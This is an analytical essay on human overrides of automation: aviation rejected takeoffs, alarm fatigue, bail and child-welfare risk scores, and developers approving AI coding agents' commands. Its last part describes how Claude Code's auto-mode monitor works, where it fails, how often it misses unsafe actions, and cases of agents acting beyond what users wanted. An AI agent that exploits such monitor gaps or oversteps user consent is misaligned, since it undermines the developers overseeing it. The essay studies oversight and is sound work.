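At that weight, an aircraft near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet a second, so a delay of one or two seconds uses up several hundred feet of runway. If the crew begins to stop after V1, an overrun is virtually certain, and q in the formula is close to 1. If crashing after takeoff is 20 times as bad as running off the end of the runway, the pilot should stop only when there is more than a 5% chance that the aircraft can't fly. The test driver in an earlier section had a threshold of 0.01%, because pulling over a car is almost always safe.

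The FAA guide counts 97 overruns after rejected takeoffs between 1959 and 2003, of which 57 were accidents that killed more than 400 people in total. The crew began to stop above V1 in 55% of the 97 cases. In about 52%, the aircraft could have continued the takeoff and landed safely.

The 52% is a judgement made in hindsight, as the guide acknowledges, and covers only stops that ended badly. When a crew continues with a fault and lands normally, the event is rarely reported outside the airline. Still, the accident records reviewed for the guide include virtually no passenger or cargo flight in which the crew decided to continue and the aircraft then proved unable to fly.

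### What made the pilots stop

Engine failures or warnings prompted only 21% of these stops. The rest followed burst tyres, warning lights, noises, vibration, steering trouble and other problems. In one accident, the copilot's side window opened four knots past V1. The crew rejected the takeoff, and the aircraft hit a fence and caught fire.

A burst tyre during takeoff is a vivid cue with little hazard. It can sound like an engine fault or shake the aircraft until the instruments are hard to read. Flying pieces of rubber sometimes damage an engine or the hydraulics, but continuing the takeoff usually has no serious consequences. Stopping at high speed is much riskier because the aircraft has lost some of its braking and may have as little as 40% of the runway left. If the crew takes off and returns to land, it can use the full length.

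*Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (Van Es, 2010) describes a captain at Frankfurt who felt severe vibration after a loud bang, decided the aircraft was unsafe to fly, and managed to stop on the runway. A tyre had caused the vibration. The captain later said he had never experienced such strong vibration in an aircraft or imagined it was possible.

Training is part of the explanation, as it was at Three Mile Island. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1990) wrote to the FAA that simulator sessions almost always used engine failures, although tyre failures led to more high-speed stops. Van Es adds that pilots can check an engine failure against their instruments and a fixed rule, but have little to help them judge whether a shaking aircraft will fly.

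However, van Es's own figures suggest that practice isn't enough. Between 1980 and 1993, engine failures and engine warnings, the emergencies that pilots had rehearsed most, accounted for half of the stops after V1 that crews shouldn't have made.

### A speed, a short list and fewer warnings

The aviation industry's remedy leaves much less for the pilot to judge at high speed. Many airlines and manufacturers divide the takeoff into three phases, which van Es describes:

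- Up to about 80 or 100 knots, the crew should stop for any fault or warning.
- From there to V1, the crew should stop only for an engine failure or a condition that affects the safe handling of the aircraft.
- After V1, the crew should continue unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

The rule for rejecting a takeoff allows crews more reasons to stop when stopping is safe than when it is dangerous. Slides from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, show that crews begin 76% of rejected takeoffs at 80 knots or less and only 2% above 120 knots. Most overruns happen in the rejected takeoffs that begin above 120 knots.

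Some manufacturers have made the rule more specific. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* reports that Airbus recommends continuing the takeoff after a single tyre failure if there is no sign of other damage and the aircraft is within 20 knots of V1. A crew that follows this advice doesn't have to base the decision on how alarming the vibration feels.

Pilots also had to unlearn the common description of V1 as the "decision speed", because a pilot who starts deciding at V1 will begin to brake after it. The NTSB asked the FAA to redefine V1 as the speed at which the crew is committed to the takeoff, and one large US airline has pilots finish calling out "V1" by the time the aircraft reaches that speed.

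The third part of the remedy is alert inhibition, in which the aircraft withholds less important warnings at critical moments. The NTSB had found that false or minor warnings near V1 led crews to make high-speed stops that ended in accidents. Most modern aircraft suppress such warnings from about 80 knots until the plane is 1,500 feet up. Engineers decide in advance, with plenty of time, which faults are significant enough to interrupt a pilot during this period. If they wrongly classify a fault as minor, the crew won't be warned until later.

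No list covers every reason to stop. *Exception to the Rule* (Lacagnina, 2019) describes a crew who were right to stop several seconds after V1 because the nose would not lift. The rule allows pilots to stop after V1 if the aircraft is "unsafe to fly", but leaves much of that decision to their judgement. After a Ryanair crew rejected a takeoff above V1 following a sudden unexplained disturbance, investigators criticised the guidance for leaving so much to the pilot, the Flight Safety Foundation reports.

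A rule against rejecting a takeoff above V1 can't prevent every slip. Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* relays the case of a first officer at London Gatwick in June 2024 who heard the automated "V1" call and pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving a hand to the control column. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres to spare, and fire crews put out a brake fire. The first officer could not explain the action.

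### Did the remedy work?

The industry released its training package in 1993. Van Es compared accidents and serious incidents before and after, using 135 cases worldwide in which the crew began to stop after V1. The percentages in the study correspond to these counts:

| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Should have continued | 32 (51%) | 32 (44%) |
| Right to stop | 21 (33%) | 23 (32%) |
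| Unclear | 10 (16%) | 17 (24%) |
| Total | 63 | 72 |

The rate per takeoff fell by 25% because air traffic grew. But the share of wrong decisions barely changed. It fell from 51% to 44%, which could easily be chance in samples this small, and only from 60% to 58% when the unclear cases are excluded.

Wrong stops per takeoff fell by about a third, and justified stops fell by a little over a quarter. If pilots had become much better at telling dangerous faults from harmless ones, wrong stops should have fallen much further than justified ones. It looks more as if pilots simply had fewer reasons to consider stopping. Van Es names better engines, tyres and maintenance, along with alert inhibition, as possible causes, and finds no clear proof that the training caused the declines.

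Boeing was more optimistic. Aviation Week's *Boeing Says Industry/FAA Efforts To Reduce Overrun Accidents Paying Off* reports that overrun events fell from 28 in the 1980s to 22 in the 1990s while takeoffs rose by nearly 50%, so the rate fell by almost half. Boeing led the work on the training package and had an interest in its success. Van Es also included turboprops and smaller jets, whose manufacturers may not have promoted the training. In Flight Safety Foundation data from 1995 to early 2008, stopping above V1 was still the most common risk factor when aircraft left the runway during takeoff.

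### Why people stop answering alarms

Suppressing minor warnings may also make people take the remaining ones more seriously. After many false alarms, people tend to respond slowly to new ones or ignore them, which is called the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces many false alarms to a "fail-safe" approach, in which designers set the alarm threshold very low so that the system misses few real dangers.

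Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) explain why even an excellent detector mostly gives false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one moment in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector sounds at 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones. Over 100,000 moments it will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms will be true.

People tend to answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their participants did this. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

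Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them will be right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random 75% will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The loss from matching is far greater when alarms are usually false but a missed one is serious. In the first section, a needless stop counted as a loss of 1 and a missed hazard as a loss of 99. With those values and 1,000 alarms, 100 of them true, someone who answers every alarm makes 900 needless stops, for a total loss of 900. Someone who matches answers 10% of the alarms, makes 90 needless stops and misses 90 real hazards, for a total loss of 9,000.

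The obvious solution is to let people check whether an alarm is valid. In laboratory experiments, access to this information greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, even when checking took effort. But the result depended on how busy people were, and Faust and his colleagues had a hundred alarms to check while running a reactor.

False alarms can also cancel the benefit of a warning system. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looked for hazards in road scenes while listening for warning sounds. An early warning sped up detection by about 0.4 seconds even when the warnings were only 80% reliable, as long as the errors were in timing. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings didn't help at any level of reliability. The two experiments also differed in how common hazards were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

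The evidence for the cry-wolf effect is weaker outside the laboratory. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a modelling study of flood warnings, notes that many researchers consider the effect a myth. In one experiment it cites, false alarms had little influence, and there was no evidence that reducing them would make people significantly more likely to follow weather warnings. This may be because most people get only a few severe weather warnings a year and can see the weather for themselves. The laboratory results probably apply better to control room operators, and perhaps to developers who approve an AI coding agent's commands all day.

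## Caseworkers and judges who override risk scores

Many child-welfare agencies and courts in the United States give caseworkers and judges a computer-generated risk score, often with a recommendation they can override. An override is a small-scale halt, because the person refuses one recommended action. The hazard is the harm that would follow from accepting a bad recommendation, such as leaving a child in danger or jailing someone who posed no risk.

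These overrides are useful evidence because researchers know what the system recommended, what the person did instead and, in some cases, what happened afterwards.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The first version also estimated the probability of another report about the same child. Hotline workers saw a single number from 1 to 20, the highest score for any child in the case on either measure. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without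 an investigation.

For a time, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros in place of parts of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recomputed what each score should have been and compared it with the one that workers saw. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals up to December 2017.

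Among calls with the same displayed score, workers investigated those with wrong scores at a different rate from those with correct scores, so they weren't simply following the score.

| Calls | Displayed score or label was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15: share investigated | Almost 60% of calls whose score was too low | About 30% of the others |
| Displayed score of 11–15: share of investigated calls that led to services | More than half of calls whose score was too low | 15% of the others |
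| Labelled mandatory: share investigated | 57% of wrongly labelled calls | 66% of all labelled calls |

The figures on services are a check that doesn't depend on the recomputed score. A social worker visited each investigated family and decided whether to open a case, and the under-scored families needed help much more often.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled calls, and over-scored calls below the top range showed no comparable pattern. Caution could explain some of this, since an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than missed abuse. Many of the errors were also small, so a call whose correct score was just below the mandatory threshold may still have been serious.

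The workers had an unusually good basis for their overrides. They heard the call and could look up hundreds of items in the county's records, including the correct history that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They had also done the job without a score before 2016. If the tool had used correct data but weighed it badly, the workers would not have had this advantage. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired after the launch would do as well.

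For calls that the tool should have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, so the tool clearly changed what workers did. It is slightly puzzling, then, that after the launch workers investigated these calls about equally often whether the displayed score was right or far too low. Perhaps the tool led them to read the records more closely. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of algorithmic support for child-protection workers, with a sample of 4,681. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29%, and Grimon and Mills report that workers became better at scrutinising other information that the algorithm emphasised.

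The Allegheny study shows that overrides can track real hazard. But nobody measured how upsetting each call was, so the study doesn't rule out that workers were responding to alarming details that happened to accompany real risk.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The services figures cover only families that the county investigated. Researchers who study bail have the same difficulty, which they call the selective labels problem. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime.

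Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate these missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges received an algorithm's risk scores and recommendations to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

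A judge may override the algorithm to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree with it about who is risky. In the terms of the first section, these are differences in threshold and sensitivity, respectively. To isolate sensitivity, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

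This comparison requires outcomes for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the researchers could estimate them:

1. Take all defendants at or below a given risk score.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
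3. Plot the judges on a graph, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are hidden. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group went free.
4. Repeat this for other risk scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

Using the random assignment, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used best-case and worst-case assumptions beyond that, the share was still at least 87%. Without the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with any share from 0% to 98%.

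They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though the standard error is 14 points. The overall averages make this less surprising. About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. The judges kept 17% of defendants in jail, and the group they released was, if anything, slightly riskier than defendants as a whole.

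The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent offences. Both facts count against the objection that judges might have had a different aim.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This doesn't look like luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64). Years of experience, political party and a background as a prosecutor didn't predict skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

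That group is defined generously, since it includes any judge with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm. Its members overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges did and treated the facts the algorithm used in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in information that the judges could see but the algorithm didn't use, including the defendant's address, details of the charge and notes from a pretrial officer.

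To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The more skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, so departing from its predictions helped. The less skilled judges would have done better if they had followed the predictions of their model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a similar result from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose model of judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

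The less skilled judges were more reluctant than the skilled ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was especially predictive of misconduct. They were more willing to release defendants charged with violence against an adult or flagged for aggravating factors, both of which did predict misconduct. This doesn't fit a simple salience explanation, because a violent charge is much more striking than a missing phone number.

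### After a shocking case

A better test of salience uses vivid events that provide almost no information about the next defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied what judges did after a hearing in which someone on pretrial release faced a new charge of homicide or another serious violent crime. A different judge had usually released that person.

Over the next four shifts, judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. The rate fell by 5.6 points among less skilled judges and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points among more skilled judges. If these two estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points and falls just short of conventional significance. The release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by an insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

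The researchers consider this an overreaction, partly because misconduct among released defendants hardly changed afterwards. That evidence is weak, because even if 40% of the additional people in jail would have committed misconduct, the rate among those released would have fallen by less than 2 points, which is smaller than the standard error of 2.5. Their other evidence is better. The judges' release rate returned to normal by the fourth shift, which is hard to explain if they had learned something lasting about risk, and most of the additional detentions were of people the algorithm recommended releasing.

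Doctors seem to react similarly. Angelova and colleagues cite Singh (2021), who found that after complications in a vaginal or caesarean delivery, obstetricians were more likely to use the other method for their next patient, and that patients did worse as a result.

Striking details can mislead even when they are relevant. In the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges often released high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. They released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that judges give too much weight to highly salient information.

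### A county where the algorithm did worse

The 90% figure may not apply to other courts or algorithms. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a well-known risk tool, in a randomly selected group of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 24% of the cases where the judge had.

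Nobody knows what share of defendants would have behaved well if released without cash bail, but random assignment should make that share the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

Showing the judge the tool's recommendations didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions, and there was no clear sign that it helped the judge choose which recommendations to override. But the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, with many more false positives (cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it).

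Part of that gap may reflect the tool's stricter threshold rather than worse sensitivity. Where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25%. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing judges and algorithm at the same release rate, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

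Some overrides may come from a general distrust of algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. Most participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked for airline passengers. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. In one experiment, they chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Four of the experiments varied whether participants first saw the model's forecasts, a human's, both, or neither. Any forecasts they saw came with the right answers.

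Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airline rankings. Yet in all four experiments, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model outperform the human. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although the difference wasn't significant in one experiment.

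In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The lower confidence in the model could be a salience effect, because a single bad forecast is easier to notice than a lower average error, but the experiments didn't vary how striking the errors were.

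Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and found the effect again. Still, the participants were mostly young adults in a university laboratory or online workers, and they could earn at most $10 in the laboratory or $1 online for accurate forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Permission to override may therefore make people more willing to use a system.

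Algorithm appreciation is psychologists' term for the opposite tendency, trusting an algorithm's advice more than a person's. The 2015 experiments also showed signs of it, since people who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70). The two findings can both be true if people start out trusting an algorithm and then judge its errors harshly. The Allegheny workers showed neither tendency strongly, since they changed their decisions when the score arrived but still rejected it selectively.

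### What good overriders have that others lack

Studies of lending also suggest that private information improves human decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision after an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more "soft" information, which doesn't fit neatly into a database, and less when their own incentives conflicted with the lender's. UCLA Anderson Review describes a mortgage study in which remote loan officers rejected more applicants because they lacked local knowledge, even though those applicants were no riskier.

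Extra information alone doesn't ensure good overrides, as the less skilled judges show. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which doctors' departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, mostly had no measurable justification. They also cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. People may need encouragement to look for specific reasons to override. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

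Feedback is the second likely difference, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition suggest. Bail judges get little of it, because they can't see what a detained defendant would have done if released, and a different judge usually handles any new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment that gave them immediate feedback, and considerably worse in studies that didn't. But participants in *Algorithm Aversion* also got feedback after every forecast, and it made them less likely to choose the algorithm, even though it was the better forecaster. People who override risk scores probably need to see how often they and the algorithm are each right over many cases, as well as the latest mistake.

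Trials in child welfare suggest that people can work well with risk scores. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors had the usual records for each referral, and for a randomly chosen group they also saw a risk score. When they had the score, supervisors arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial shows that the score helped supervisors, but not that their overrides improved on the score.

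Some overrides depend on who will take the blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that an algorithm's recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation protects the judge if the decision goes wrong. By contrast, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

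## Developers who approve the actions of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to edit files and run commands on a computer. Because some commands can delete data or publish secrets, many agents request the developer's approval before running one. A caseworker who overrides a risk score can usually read the file first, but a developer may have to make dozens of decisions in an afternoon, each about a line or two of text and each interrupting other work.

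### How permission prompts work

Before an agent runs a command, it shows the text of the command in a permission prompt and waits for the developer to approve or refuse it. A refusal blocks only that action, and the agent can try something else.

Developers can also reduce the number of approval prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they can write rules that let certain commands run without approval, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let almost any command through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

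Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review and undo later.
2. For most other actions, a second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
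3. The model first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it looks again and reasons more carefully.
4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscribers on 14 August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

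### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study that compared auto mode with human review. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

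The testers refused the command 143 times, a hit rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the other cells in this table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught very little that auto mode missed. If they had reviewed only the 116 commands it allowed and made the same choices, the combined system would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

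The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone can't establish approval fatigue, the developers' term for approving by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users do this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would approve 99.9% of commands. The planted command is much better evidence because the researchers knew it should be refused.

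Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do, and users tend to have opinions about that. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who rejects a plan probably wants a different feature or approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well people spot danger.

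### Limits of the comparison, and the cost of needless blocks

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in letting it run longer without interruption. It also chose the dangerous commands and doesn't list them, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was or whether the commands happened to be ones the automated check is good at catching.

The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose company's database is at stake may read more carefully, and also knows things the testers couldn't, such as which database is live and which files nobody has backed up. The Allegheny County hotline workers could reject faulty risk scores partly because they had this kind of extra information. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

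Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

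Auto mode also blocks some harmless actions. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. Adding the second stage prevented most of these needless blocks but let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

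Suppose 100 out of 100,000 commands are dangerous. With a hit rate of 89% and a needless-block rate of 0.4%, the check would stop 89 of them and block about 400 harmless commands. A needless block usually leads to one retry. Reviewers with the testers' hit rate would stop about 14 of the 100. If they refused 3% of all prompts, as real users do, they would also refuse nearly 3,000 harmless commands, though often for good reasons unrelated to danger. On these numbers, the check is better than the typical reviewer both at stopping dangerous commands and at letting harmless ones through, unless danger is much rarer than I have assumed and retries are burdensome.

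Auto mode's check isn't necessarily better than a careful reviewer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Users know what they agreed to if they read the prompt. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) describes an outside stress test of auto mode, which mainly found that the check let unsafe actions through.

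### Silent and visible defects in finished code

Anthropic's study didn't vary how noticeable the danger was. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so, although its participants were accepting finished code rather than approving commands.

Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. In the last two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and which a comment pointed out. All participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, and the silent defect was that its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

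Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues say that people readily identified the visible defects, but don't report a separate fix rate for them. That rate would mean little, because nobody could hand in a task until its checks passed. Besides being vivid, a failed check gave participants information about the defect and prevented them from moving on, so the study can't isolate the effect of vividness.

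Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of success. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But 23 of the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In 40 cases, participants tested something specific to the task, and in 35 of those the result could expose the defect. Five times, participants had that evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In the refund task, testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error at once, whereas testing a cancelled charge would have seemed diligent but revealed nothing.

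A visible failure may also have made people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, people caught roughly 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure, so any lasting benefit was too small to detect.

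### What makes users interrupt an agent

Developers can also stop an agent while it is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how the number of interruptions per turn changes with experience. A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops working.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
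| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. New users also had less reason to interrupt, because at the time Claude Code asked them to approve each action by default. And interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when a command does irreversible damage in less than a second.

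Developers' reasons for interrupting coding agents have little to do with danger. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Developers most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing a harmful action was not among the five most common reasons. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by letting the agent finish and then asking for a correction.

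Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers directly why they step in.

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked for | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
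| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

People who use other kinds of agents give similar reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Participants stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or ignored a preference. Sometimes they discovered the preference only by watching. A person who had asked for toothpaste might not think about the brand until the agent picked the wrong one. Some participants also took over to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo, particularly if they had already had to repeat a task.

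So users mostly stop agents that depart from what they want, much as drivers of partially automated cars felt unsafe almost only when the car did something unwanted. This doesn't prove that users neglect hazard, because agents probably misunderstand tasks far more often than they propose destructive commands, so even a perfect supervisor would intervene mostly over misunderstandings. But users may still miss hazards that don't look like a departure from the task, such as a clean-up command that deletes slightly too much.

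Wu and colleagues also found that developers who carefully review an agent's code are not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. But 21% of all respondents said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

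In Tang, Chen and colleagues' *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), human supervision helped agents avoid manipulative website designs, but it also narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental load.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

There are at least four possible explanations. People may stop reading after many similar prompts, which psychologists call habituation. They may miss dangerous commands because these are rare. They may lack the skill to recognise them. Or they may look closely only when a vivid cue makes them suspect a problem.

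The second explanation, from research on visual search, is the prevalence effect. People looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

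*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that people miss rare targets mainly because their threshold for reporting one rises, while their sensitivity stays about the same. Attention may matter too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

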